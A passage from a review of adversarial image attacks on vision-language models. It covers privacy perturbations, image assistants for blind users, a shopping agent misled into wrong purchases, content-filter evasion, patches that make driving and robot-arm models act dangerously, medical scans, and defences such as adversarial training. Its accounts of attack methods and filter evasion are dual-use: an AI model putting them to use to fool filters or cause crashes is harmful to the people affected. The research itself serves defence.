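| BLIP-2 | 19.6% | 6.1% | 0.114 | 0.302 |

VIP hid more objects and kept the captions closer to the originals. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable, since the caption should no longer mention the hidden object and the boxes covered more than 60% of the image on average. Because the boxes were so large, the test gives little evidence about hiding something small, such as a name badge.

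The comparison also favors VIP because only the adapted attack had a perturbation budget. VIP's images scored 0.77 to 0.89 for structural similarity to the originals (1 means identical), while the adapted attack's scored about 0.99. The changes were easiest to see in flat areas such as a clear sky. When the researchers limited VIP to 20/255, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%, both more than under the adapted attack. Even then, captions of VIP's images stayed closer to the originals, so its clearest advantage is preserving the rest of the picture. Without its budget, the adapted attack still hid fewer objects than VIP and distorted the images more.

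The attack checked every 100 steps whether the model still detected the object, and stopped once it did not. This is reasonable for protecting a photograph against a known model and question, but the detection rates may be too optimistic for other questions. Computing a protected photograph took about one minute for BLIP-2, two for InstructBLIP and four for LLaVA.

The owner has a harder task than these tests suggest. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues computed each alteration on the same model that then read the photograph, but an owner seldom knows which model will be used. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whichever of the attacker and defender moves second has a large advantage. In most attacks that is the attacker, who adapts to a model the developer has already released. Here the owner publishes the photograph first, and anyone who wants to read it can later blur it slightly, try several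 models or wait for a better one.

The same technique could also help the people content filters are meant to stop. Someone who posts an intimate picture of a former partner has technically the same goal as the privacy-minded owner: they want viewers, but not the filter, to recognise the person.

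## Image assistants, shopping agents and content filters

The harm done by an arbitrary wrong answer depends on who supplied the image, who acts on the answer and whether anyone can check the answer against the image. Blind users of image assistants are the clearest example of people who cannot check.

### What blind people use image assistants for

Be My AI, a feature of the app Be My Eyes, sends a photograph to OpenAI and reads the resulting description aloud. Microsoft's Seeing AI works similarly. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who already used such tools. About 77% used them at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries. Roughly two thirds said they would usually rely on AI alone to read a food label, and more than 45% said the same of medicine labels.

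In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) recorded how 20 blind and low-vision people used an image assistant over two weeks in late 2024. They built the app for the study, modelling it on Seeing AI and using GPT-4o as the vision-language model. The 551 recorded uses included checking cheese for mould, finding an airline seat and making sure a guide dog was still beside the treadmill. The most common stated aims were identifying an object (21%) and reading text, numbers or graphics (14%). About two thirds of the uses were in somebody's home.

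*More Than Just Access* (2026) reports from interviews that the most consistent uses were still describing images, reading documents and identifying objects. The number of users is probably growing, since Meta offers free camera glasses to every legally blind veteran in the United States, more than 130,000 people (*The Future Is for Everyone*, 2026). Apple's *Accessibility Features* lists a function that describes any picture on the screen, including scanned bills and personal records.

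### What providers warn about

The warnings differ in strength. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* tells users not to use the feature for medicines, dosages "or other safety issues". Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) states that the app is not always accurate, that nobody should use it where they could be harmed, and that it should not be a blind person's main way of learning about their surroundings. According to Gadget Hacks, Apple advises against relying on its live descriptions in emergencies, in high-risk situations or for navigation.

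The strongest warning about Meta's glasses is in the terms of use, which tell users not to rely on the AI, according to UploadVR. The Blinded Veterans Association's *Meta Glasses Training Guide for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2025) is milder, saying that the first answer is sometimes wrong and that a few tries or a more specific question may help. It also promises that a precise question about a banknote will produce the correct answer. Kelley, who reviewed the glasses for the American Foundation for the Blind, found them less dependable. The glasses described a lamp as slightly to the left when it was right of centre, and Kelley judged them too slow and inaccurate for crossing a street. The Seeing Eye, a guide-dog school, says on its *Meta Glasses* page that training with the glasses is optional and is kept from competing with the core safety skills.

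These warnings all cover ordinary mistakes, not images that someone has altered, and many users disregard them. Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents would usually rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, although several tools advise against it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told participants not to base critical decisions only on the app, but some still used it to identify medicines and confirm doses.

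### When a stranger controls the picture

When users photograph their own kitchen cupboard, an attacker has no image file to alter. The attacker would have to print a pattern on the packaging that still worked when photographed, and even a slight blur stopped most of the alterations that Yuan and colleagues tested on closed models. Most of the uses in the diary study would therefore be hard to attack.

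Pictures found online, by contrast, can reach the model more or less as the attacker published them, because a phone user can hold a finger on a public picture and send it straight to Be My AI. Apple's function also describes pictures on web pages. In the diary study, participants gave describing digital content as their aim in only about 2% of uses, but eight of the 20 used the app to describe a computer screen when their screen reader failed.

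Few people would have a reason to publish altered photographs just to mislead blind readers in unpredictable ways, though a vandal or someone harassing a particular person might. A likelier source may be people who alter their own photographs to protect them from models, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues propose. A blind friend who relies on such a model then misses whatever the owner hid from it, although the owner meant to share it.

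A scammer has a stronger motive but less use for an arbitrary error. Kaspersky's *How people with visual impairments can stay safe from cyberthreats* describes trying Be My AI on fake web pages. The assistant passed the test, though Kaspersky advises against trusting it unquestioningly. To defeat such a check, a scammer needs the assistant to leave out the warning signs but still describe what sounds like a bank's real page. An unrelated description, such as a giraffe in an enclosure, won't lead the victim to type in a password.

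### Why a fluent error is hard to catch

A sighted person can check a description by looking at the picture, but a blind person usually has to compare it with something else. The usual methods, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), are to use another sense, retake the photograph from a different angle or against a different background, or run the image through a second app. Background knowledge also helps. One person interviewed for *More Than Just Access* caught a wrong measurement only because they knew the subject.

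These methods work best on things within reach. Users can shake a tin they are holding, and they know what to expect in their own kitchen. They can't handle the objects in a stranger's photograph on a web page or retake the picture, and it could plausibly show almost anything. Users are therefore least able to check when an attacker can alter the file.

A second app remains useful for checking online pictures. When Wang and colleagues attacked the vision encoder, different models gave unrelated descriptions of the same altered photograph, so two independent apps would probably contradict each other. But two apps that share a model could make the same mistake, and Garg and colleagues note that the three AI tools their respondents used most (Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT) all ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class. A targeted attack would also be harder to catch by comparing apps, because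 it aims to make every model it fools report the same content.

People often don't check what these assistants tell them. More than half of the survey's respondents rarely, if ever, asked a sighted person to verify a product description. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of how blind people converse with such assistants, users checked text less often than descriptions or locations. One trusted the app's reading of text on packages because "the app would not invent information". *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is.

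Users can miss wrong answers. In the diary study, participants gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5, although it answered 22.2% of their answerable follow-up questions wholly or partly wrongly. Low ratings typically came when a user acted on the answer at once or asked someone who could see. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend looked and found some. Wrong answers about text, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg, were especially hard to notice. An untargeted attack doesn't reliably produce errors this believable, because the attacker doesn't control whether the model writes a plausible sentence or obvious gibberish.

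### Comparing attacks with ordinary errors

For their second study, Garg and colleagues took 1,859 photographs of products from the VizWiz collection, all by blind people. In 1,130 of them the product was blurred, rotated, partly out of frame or otherwise badly photographed, but sighted people could still recognise it. Four researchers checked every caption by hand and accepted it only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. These are the shares of correct captions:

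| Model | Good photographs | Flawed photographs | More than one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Flaws in photographs alone lowered Llama 3.2 90B's accuracy by 42 percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that PGD lowered a smaller Llama 3.2 model's accuracy by at most 10.4 points, but it used different questions and probably a weak attack. Strong attacks do far more damage than blur. Malik and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VizWiz questions from about 44% to zero, but they had the model's weights, which an attacker on Be My AI would not have. For the closed models behind most of these assistants, nobody has published a recent error rate under untargeted attack to compare with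 the ordinary error rate.

The figures also measure different kinds of failure. Garg and colleagues counted a caption as wrong if it said "beans" without the type of bean, and their survey respondents named missing details as the most frequent problem. An untargeted attack more often produces a caption about a different subject. Ordinary errors can still be dangerous. One respondent's assistant identified tinned pears as peaches, and the respondent's husband was severely allergic to peaches.

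Ordinary errors are far more common in everyday use than errors caused by attacks. If someone had altered one in every 1,000 pictures that users submitted in the diary study, and every alteration had succeeded, the share of wrong answers would have risen from 22.2% to about 22.3%. Newer models probably make fewer ordinary mistakes than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Still, attacks would have to become much more frequent, or ordinary errors much rarer, before attacks caused a noticeable share of all errors.

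This average is a poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately attacks a user. Users can often correct an ordinary error by taking a better photograph, and Be My AI asks for another one if the first is out of focus. An adversarial image may be in focus, so it may not trigger that request. Resubmitting the same file gives the model the same altered pixels.

### A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing

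Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a simulated online shop to measure how adversarial product pictures affect an agent that acts on its own answers. The agent receives a command such as "buy a sweater" and takes a screenshot of the shop. A vision-language model outputs an action and a short reason, and a program clicks on the chosen product. The cycle repeats until the agent buys something or runs out of attempts.

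Paredes La Torre tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three attacks, each with a budget of 16/255 and 630 trials per model. Two used the model's own weights. These were PGD from a random starting point and the Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly the same but starts from the unaltered picture. The third needed only four public CLIP encoders. It adjusted coarse and fine patterns in the image, instead of individual pixels, to push the encoders' features away from those of the original picture.

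Without an attack, LLaVA bought the right product in 90.2% of trials and Qwen in 98.3%. The table gives the published success rates of the attacks next to the fall in correct purchases:

| Attack | LLaVA, success rate | LLaVA, points lost | Qwen, success rate | Qwen, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 52.6% | 42.8 | 6.5% | 4.8 |
| PGD | 53.8% | 44.0 | 7.7% | 6.0 |
| CLIP features | 66.9% | 57.1 | 15.5% | 13.8 |

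Paredes La Torre defines success as making the agent buy a particular wrong product. But each published success rate is exactly 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so any wrong outcome seems to have counted, including mistakes the agent would have made without an attack. LLaVA made such mistakes in 9.8% of the trials with unaltered pictures. The percentage-point drop in correct purchases is therefore a better measure of the attacks' effect.

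Two other details support this reading. The CLIP attack had the highest success rates, although its formula doesn't include a target product. And in one printed example, the user asked for pants, the altered picture showed a sweatshirt, and the agent chose a golf bag. Paredes La Torre presents this as a successful attack, even though the agent didn't choose the product with the altered picture. The rates therefore overstate how often an attacker can make the agent buy a chosen product, but they are useful evidence of how often an attack leads it to buy an arbitrary one.

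LLaVA's large losses under the CLIP attack are not surprising, because one of the four encoders was the 336-by-336-pixel version of CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses as its vision encoder. This made the attack grey-box for LLaVA. Qwen has a different encoder, so its results test whether the attack transfers.

Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen is much more robust. It did withstand these attacks much better, but the CLIP attack did more damage to Qwen than either attack that used Qwen's weights. An attacker who has the weights can also submit the CLIP images, so the two white-box attacks must have fallen well short of the worst case. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* gives another reason to doubt the conclusion, because its attack on the vision encoder changed what Qwen2.5-VL-3B described in 93.7% of photographs, with a slightly smaller budget. However, a caption changes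 more easily than a choice among a few products, and in the shop the altered picture was only one part of a screenshot.

### Who would attack a shopping agent

In a real shop, sellers control their own product pictures. A seller who wants more sales needs the agent to buy a specific product, and an arbitrary error rarely causes that. If a shop has three products and the agent picks a wrong one at random, it picks the seller's product half the time. With 100 products, the chance is about 1%. A seller who made their own product unrecognisable would mostly drive agents away from it. Paredes La Torre's altered sweatshirt, priced at $7,400, illustrates how a fraudulent seller could profit, but only from a targeted attack. Paredes La Torre also cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues, in which attacks on agents running on GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 succeeded up to 75% of the time.

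Someone who wants agents to fail doesn't need to control which error they make. A website owner who doesn't want automated visitors, for example, could deter them with a picture that confuses every agent but doesn't bother human customers. This might work like Hoscilowicz and Janicki's altered screenshot of the BBC's home page, which made several open models less certain of their answers. A saboteur with access to a shop's pictures could also cause errors that make customers distrust the agent or burden the shop with returns.

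Customers have a better chance of noticing the error than blind users of an image assistant, but they may notice it too late. A confirmation page that shows the golf bag would let them see the mistake before payment, but if the agent pays by itself, they would find out only from the receipt or the parcel. The agent's explanation in this example was that the product "is a pair of pants", so anyone who read only the log would have thought the purchase was correct.

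### Content filters

The attacker normally supplies the image that a content filter checks. Someone uploading a prohibited picture can take their time altering it and needs the filter to miss it only once, because other people can copy it once it is online. Viewers may have been looking for the picture and have no reason to report it. The person it harms, such as someone in an intimate photograph, may not learn of it for a long time.

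When a vision-language model acts as the filter, the effect of an arbitrary error also depends on the software around it. Suppose the operator asks the model whether a picture breaks the rules and blocks the upload if the answer is "yes". A "no" lets the picture through, but so does any answer the software doesn't recognise, including gibberish. If the operator instead publishes a picture only after a clear "no" and sends everything else to a human moderator, gibberish no longer gets a picture past the filter. It does give the moderator more work, so an attacker can use it to overload the service.

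Meta tested its own filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, against altered images in 2024. In 2023, outside researchers Dong and colleagues got 4 of 100 large altered portraits past the filter for pictures of people in Google's Bard.

A rate of 4% looks low, but an uploader can try more than one picture. If each altered picture had an independent 4% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so is

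$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87.$$

Real attempts to evade a filter are not independent, since a filter that recognises one picture will probably recognise a similar one. A service can also suspend an account after a few blocked uploads. The number of attempts a service allows may therefore matter as much as the filter's accuracy on a single image.

Filters also fail when nobody attacks them. In the diary study, GPT-4o refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour but described the appearance of two others. It declined some requests to read addresses or names in letters, but read out a whole letter containing one participant's salary payments. Another participant accidentally got past a refusal by misspelling the request. An uploader may find it easier to look for such gaps by trial and error than to compute an adversarial image, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that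 real attackers mostly use simple tactics.

An alteration that makes a filter block a harmless picture also harms blind users, who lose access to information that sighted people can see. In the diary study, the app declined to answer 28 of 156 questions about text, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. A person might not want to ask a sighted stranger some of the declined questions.

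### Incidents outside research

None of these sources documents an adversarial image harming a real user of an image assistant, misleading a real shopping agent or getting past a company's filter outside a test. Apruzzese and colleagues found no such case in the AI Incident Database in 2022. Blind people told Garg and colleagues and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues about ordinary errors by the assistants, and Paredes La Torre tested attacks in a simulated shop.

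This is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because such an attack would be hard to recognise. In the European Union, Seeing AI counts as a medical device of the lowest risk class, and Microsoft asks users to report serious incidents to the company and to the national authority. Users would have to find out that a description was false before they could usefully report it. An investigator would then need the exact image file to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, but Be My Eyes deletes Be My AI's descriptions and unsaved images after 30 days.

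## Driving, robots and medical images

When a vision-language model controls a car or a robot arm, its output moves the machine, often before anyone has read it. Dolphins, a driving model built on OpenFlamingo, outputs commands such as "Keep going straight", which other software translates into wheel speeds and steering angles. LMDrive, also a driving model, passes its output to a small network that plots the next points on the car's path, and a controller then sets the brake, throttle and steering. OpenVLA, a model for robot arms, outputs tokens that directly represent movements.

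A wrong description doesn't always lead to a wrong movement. "Keep going straight" may still be the right command if Dolphins describes a dog on the pavement as a suitcase, but it could kill someone if the description omits a pedestrian on a crossing. The share of wrong descriptions is therefore a poor estimate of the share of accidents. Some arbitrary errors would only make a car stop, which is usually safe in an empty street but not on a motorway.

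A radar, a fixed rule or a person can still prevent the accident if they don't rely on the same altered picture. *UniAda* (2026) attacked driving models that are not vision-language models. One of them uses both the camera's colour image and optical flow, a record of how things move between frames. Altering only the colour image misled this model less than the others, probably because the optical flow was intact. But optical flow usually comes from the same camera, so a pattern on a real billboard could affect both inputs, though it would not affect a radar.

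### Noise in the camera feed

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented ADvLM, the first attack designed for vision-language driving models. Because people phrase the same instruction differently and the view changes as the car moves, ADvLM uses GPT-4V to reword each instruction, then optimises a single image alteration across several wordings, viewpoints and frames. Its objective raises the probability of a chosen wrong response, but performance was measured by any loss of quality, so the results also show how often arbitrary errors occur. The perturbation budget was 0.1 of the pixel range, or nearly 26/255.

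With access to the weights, the ADvLM attack lowered the combined answer score of DriveLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, from 56.6 to 39.6 out of 100. Dolphins' score fell from 42.6 to 33.0. Ordinary PGD did almost as much damage, lowering the scores to 42.5 and 33.6. But when the researchers asked each question in five wordings, DriveLM lost an average of 6.6 points under ADvLM and only 1.7 under PGD.

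Zhang and colleagues also let LMDrive steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, where each wrong movement changes what the camera sees next. These are the simulator's scores for four kinds of violation, averaged over five runs, with higher numbers meaning more violations:

| Violation | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.83 | 1.45 | 2.95 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 1.99 | 5.70 | 6.87 |
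| Running a red light | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Leaving the road | 1.44 | 5.20 | 5.19 |

They then tried the attack on an experimental vehicle controlled by Dolphins, with the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs under attack and in none of ten without it. Only two of the seven deviations triggered a warning and braking within half a second. They cite an average human reaction time of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 21 metres.

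ADvLM's main tests require the model's weights. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with CAD, an explicitly untargeted attack that uses CLIP as its surrogate. GPT-4o first generates a driving mistake, then a false description of the scene that would explain it. CAD then alters the image to move its CLIP features towards that description and away from their original values, and to reverse CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe.

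With the same budget as ADvLM, CAD lowered Dolphins' score from 44.9 to 34.7 and GPT-4o's from 47.6 to 33.9. DriveLM's score, an average of five measures, fell from 53.6 to 46.3, but one of those measures, answer accuracy, stayed at 70%. In CARLA, LMDrive's driving score fell from 49.3 to 40.0. LMDrive drove poorly even without the attack, completing only 59% of the route on average, compared with 55% under attack.

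Except in the printed-patch tests described below, the researchers added noise to the digital picture after the camera had taken it. To do the same to a real car, an attacker would have to attach a device to the camera or break into the car's software. Anyone with that access could also freeze or replace the picture, so subtle noise would be useful mainly for hiding the sabotage.

### Printed patches and painted cars

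An attacker who can't access the camera feed can put a pattern where the camera will see it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues stuck printed patches on a stop sign and on a vehicle that served as an obstacle. Two small robot cars, steered by the vision-language model Dolphins, then drove around a model track. They completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only two with the patches. One car drove past the stop sign and the other ran into the obstacle.

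This is the most direct evidence that a printed untargeted attack can cause a collision. But the comparison runs had no patches, so part of the effect could have come from covering the sign and the vehicle. Runs with a random pattern of the same size would have tested this. The cars also carried radar, but Dolphins alone made the decisions.

In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a paint pattern that covers a whole car. The pattern pushes Dolphins' internal features away from their normal values, much as VEAttack does with pixels. They needed the model's weights to compute it and tested it only on rendered pictures from CARLA. It caused errors in 78% of planning tasks, 56% of prediction tasks and 28% of perception tasks. Random paint, tested for comparison, changed the wording of the answers but caused no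 errors by the same measure.

The attack weakened with distance and as the camera's angle became flatter. The flattest angle tested was 22.5 degrees, which from ten metres away puts the camera nearly four metres above the painted car. A camera on another car would see it almost from the side, so the attack may succeed less often in traffic than it did in the tests.

Kong and colleagues also report that noise over the whole picture rarely worked, with success rates between 2% and 8%. This is hard to reconcile with the ADvLM tests, where plain PGD cut Dolphins' score by about a fifth. However, the two studies define success differently, and a score can fall a long way without many answers becoming wrong enough to count as errors.

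Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patches on advertising panels in CARLA to carry out a targeted attack. At a crossing, the patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and on a motorway it was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier. They computed the patches without gradients, by trying small random changes and adjusting the pattern according to the Dolphins model's replies. Each patch took at least 6,000 queries.

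| Model | Dangerous action, no patch | Dangerous action, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The percentages are shares of video frames. The similar rates for all three models suggest that patches optimised on Dolphins transfer well.

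A driving system could ignore isolated errors by acting only when several frames agree. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of error, three wrong frames in a row would occur only 0.1% of the time. Errors caused by a patch aren't independent, though, because the patch stays in view. Fernandez and colleagues took a frame every half second and found that the dangerous recommendation typically lasted six to eight frames, or at least three seconds. A rule requiring three to five frames to agree would not have stopped it.

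A patch's effect can depend heavily on the scene it was made for. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four driving planners that are not vision-language models. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four, while a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. In a test across many drives, the patch lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3%.

### Rain, dirty lenses and black pictures

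Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how ordinary disturbances affect driving answers. They gave 12 models pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including excessive brightness, fog, rain, a dirty lens, transmission errors and video compression. They also tried completely black pictures. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. These are the scores for planning, in which the model suggests what the car should do:

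| Model | Clean pictures | Damaged pictures | Black pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| DriveLM | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| Dolphins | 52.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 |

A model that does as well with a black picture is answering from its language prior, for instance by assuming that most cars go straight ahead. This can make the models seem to cope with bad weather better than people do. People's scores on questions about how the car itself would move next fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the pictures were damaged.

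This also makes the attack results harder to interpret. Dolphins, on which most of the driving studies rely, scored higher with black pictures than with clean ones in all four of the tasks that Xie and colleagues tested. If its answers depend so little on the picture, a small drop under attack doesn't show that it is robust. DriveLM's unchanged accuracy under CAD may have the same cause. The attacks on Dolphins did change its behaviour, since optimised paint caused many errors and random paint caused none. But these results can't show how much damage the same attacks would do to a model that drives well because it uses the picture.

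A loose definition of success causes the opposite problem by making an attack look stronger than it is. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) altered driving videos to cause any error. The attack used open surrogate models. It first weakened the match between single frames and their captions, with a budget of 32/255, and then disturbed how moving objects look from one frame to the next, with a budget of 16/255. On 800 videos, it succeeded on 84.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions, 71% of Video-LLaVA's and 46.2% of Dolphins'.

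An attack counted as a success if the descriptions before and after it shared less than half of their words. "A car drives down a sunny street" and "The vehicle travels along a bright road" share only the word "a", so a change from one to the other would count. The success rates measure how often the wording changed a lot, and none of the models was driving. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that Dolphins' specialised training made it more resistant. Another possible reason is that it has learned a small driving vocabulary and repeats the same words whatever the image shows.

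### How close the tested driving models are to real cars

Fernandez and colleagues excluded models that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so that they could compare camera-only designs. This is reasonable for a comparison, but it removes one of the safeguards most likely to stop a car from hitting a barrier that its vision-language model has failed to detect. CAD's robot cars and ADvLM's vehicle also followed a single vision-language model.

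The tested models are also ageing. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studies Alpamayo, a newer driving model that produces written reasoning together with a path for the car, and notes that earlier robustness studies did not cover such systems. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested patches on larger general-purpose models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 90B, but used targeted attacks on single frames and did not test specialised driving models. The driving results therefore show that an altered image can make a vision-language model cause an accident when the model alone controls the car, but they do not provide an accident rate for cars on the road.

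### Untargeted attacks on robot arms

OpenVLA describes each movement of a robot arm with seven values. Three give the distance the gripper moves along each axis, three give its rotation, and the last opens or closes it. The model divides the range of each distance and rotation into 256 steps and picks a step much as it would pick a word.

An attacker can therefore raise the loss on the correct step in the usual way, but the "crimson" problem applies here too. If the correct step is number 100, the attacked model may choose number 101, which changes the movement by only about 0.007 in the model's units. The loss on step 100 doesn't depend on whether the arm moves slightly too far or swings across the table.

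Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed an untargeted attack that takes the size of the error into account. From the probability $p_b$ that the model gives to each step $b$, they calculate an average movement and bring it as close as possible to $y_{\text{far}}$, the end of the range farthest from the correct movement:

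$$\min_{\delta}\;\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{256} p_b\,\frac{b}{256} - y_{\text{far}}\Big)^2.$$

For a correct step of 100, the far end is step 256. If the attack pushed the model all the way there, the movement would be wrong by about 1.1 units instead of 0.007. The attack is still untargeted in purpose, because any large error counts as success. They also tried an attack on the direction of the gripper's path, which rewards movements that point away from the correct one.

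In each case, $\delta$ is a small coloured patch in the camera's view, placed so that it covers neither the robot nor the objects it has to handle. The researchers tested the patches on four versions of OpenVLA in simulation, with 500 attempts for each version. The last column gives the average error as a share of the largest possible one:

| Patch | Tasks failed | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | – |
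| Random noise | 28.3% | – |
| Raises the loss on the correct step | 99.5% | 11.4% |
| Pushes towards the far end | 100% | 17.9% |
| Changes the direction | 89.7% | 14.5% |

Raising the ordinary loss already made almost every task fail. The neighbouring-step problem hardly protected the robot, because a task takes many movements and small errors add up. The specialised attack mainly made the errors larger, which is more dangerous for people standing nearby. The failure rate doesn't measure this danger, because a task also counts as failed if the arm runs out of time without hitting anything.

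The specialised attack also transferred better. When the researchers computed the patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on real robot data and tested them on the simulated tasks, pushing towards the far end still made every task fail. With the ordinary loss, the failure rate fell to 56.4% on one group of tasks and 80% on another. But all of these models were versions of OpenVLA, so the results are no evidence about other robot-control models.

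On a real industrial arm with one fixed webcam, the patch that pushes towards the far end succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects. Wang, Han and colleagues had not adapted it to the new setting, and they describe the resulting movements as erratic and dangerous. Working out how much of the 43% the attack caused would require the same arm's failure rate with a random patch in the same place. Random noise made little difference in simulation, but real lighting, glare and camera noise could also cause failures.

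Some of the patches look a lot like the joints of a robot arm. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA was trained on too few kinds of robots and camera positions, so a patch may exploit what the model has learned about how its own arm looks. A robot with a different arm or several cameras might be harder to fool. Limits on speed and force would make an erratic movement less dangerous, because they don't depend on the camera, but they wouldn't help the robot finish its task.

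### Medical images

A hospital scan travels as a file from the scanner to an archive, and from there to a radiologist's screen or a model. To alter it on the way, an attacker would need access to the scanner, the network or the archive, which a member of staff, an outside technician or an intruder might have. A patient who uploads a photograph of a rash to an app can alter it much more easily, because they have the file, but patients rarely want a wrong diagnosis of their own illness.

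Any error would be enough for a saboteur, but someone making a false insurance claim needs the model to report a particular finding, unless the model only reports whether a disease is present.

The usual perturbation budget also means something different for a scan. Computed tomography (CT) stores density as whole numbers on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Before a person views the scan or an ordinary vision encoder processes it, software usually converts part of this scale into 256 shades of grey. For the brain, that part is often 80 units wide, so one shade covers about 0.3 units, and the smallest possible change to a stored value, one unit, shifts the picture by about 3/255. For the lungs, the range is typically about 1,500 units, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of more than 20 units. A test therefore has to specify whether the attacker alters the stored scan or the converted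 picture.

Tests on medical images also have to judge an attack's success by comparing findings instead of wording. "No evidence of pneumothorax" and "evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) share three of their four words, so the word-overlap rule that Bin Jahlan and colleagues used for driving would not count this reversal of the diagnosis as a successful attack.

Accuracy losses measured on photographs and road scenes cannot be used to estimate a medical model's losses, because scans look different and the questions about them are narrower. A fair comparison would also test the model on the same scans with ordinary scanner noise and compression as strong as the adversarial change.

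A radiologist who reads the scan independently can catch a false report, because the alteration leaves the visible anatomy intact. This check is weaker if the radiologist reads the model's report first and looks for what it describes. It may come too late if radiologists read scans in an order set by the model, since a patient with a brain bleed could wait for hours behind less urgent cases.

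## Defences and what they cost

A developer can train a model to withstand altered images, or leave the model unchanged and process each image first. Both approaches usually lower accuracy on ordinary images, which are nearly all that most applications receive. A defence therefore has to prevent enough errors under attack to make up for the errors it adds on ordinary images.

### Training on attacked images

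Adversarial training makes the untargeted attack part of the training. Early work on image classifiers already trained them on adversarial images, and Mądry and colleagues later expressed the idea as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the alterations. Malik and colleagues apply that formula to a whole vision-language model:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,t,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y\mid v+\delta,t)\Big].$$

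Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples, each with an image $v$, a prompt $t$ and a correct answer $y$. The inner maximum is the attack on the answer loss. For each batch of images, the training program fixes the weights and runs a few steps of PGD on the pixels. It then fixes the altered pixels and adjusts the weights to make the correct answers likely again. The program computes the attack on the next batch using the new weights.

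Malik and colleagues ran three PGD steps per batch at 4/255, so each update took about four forward and backward passes through the model instead of one. Training with more than three steps did not help. Under the strongest attack they tried, the caption score was 42.1 after training with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five.

### Hardening the encoder alone

Training only the vision encoder takes less compute than training the whole model, and the new encoder can then replace the old one in an existing model. The language model was trained on CLIP's features, so the new encoder's features must stay close to them.

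TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, uses labelled ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to match each altered photograph with the text of its correct label. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. Its loss for an image $v$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, v) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(v+\delta)-\phi_{\text{CLIP}}(v)\big\|_2^2,$$

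where $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{CLIP}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The attacker's part of the formula looks for the alteration that moves the new encoder's features farthest from CLIP's features for the unaltered image, and training then shortens that distance. One of the permitted alterations is no change at all, so the loss also limits how far the new encoder drifts on clean images. If the loss is 4, for example, the features of the clean image and of every altered version lie within a distance of 2 from the features that the language model expects. Sim-CLIP, by Hossain and Imteaj, also works without labels. It trains the encoder to give an image and its altered copy features that point in the same direction.

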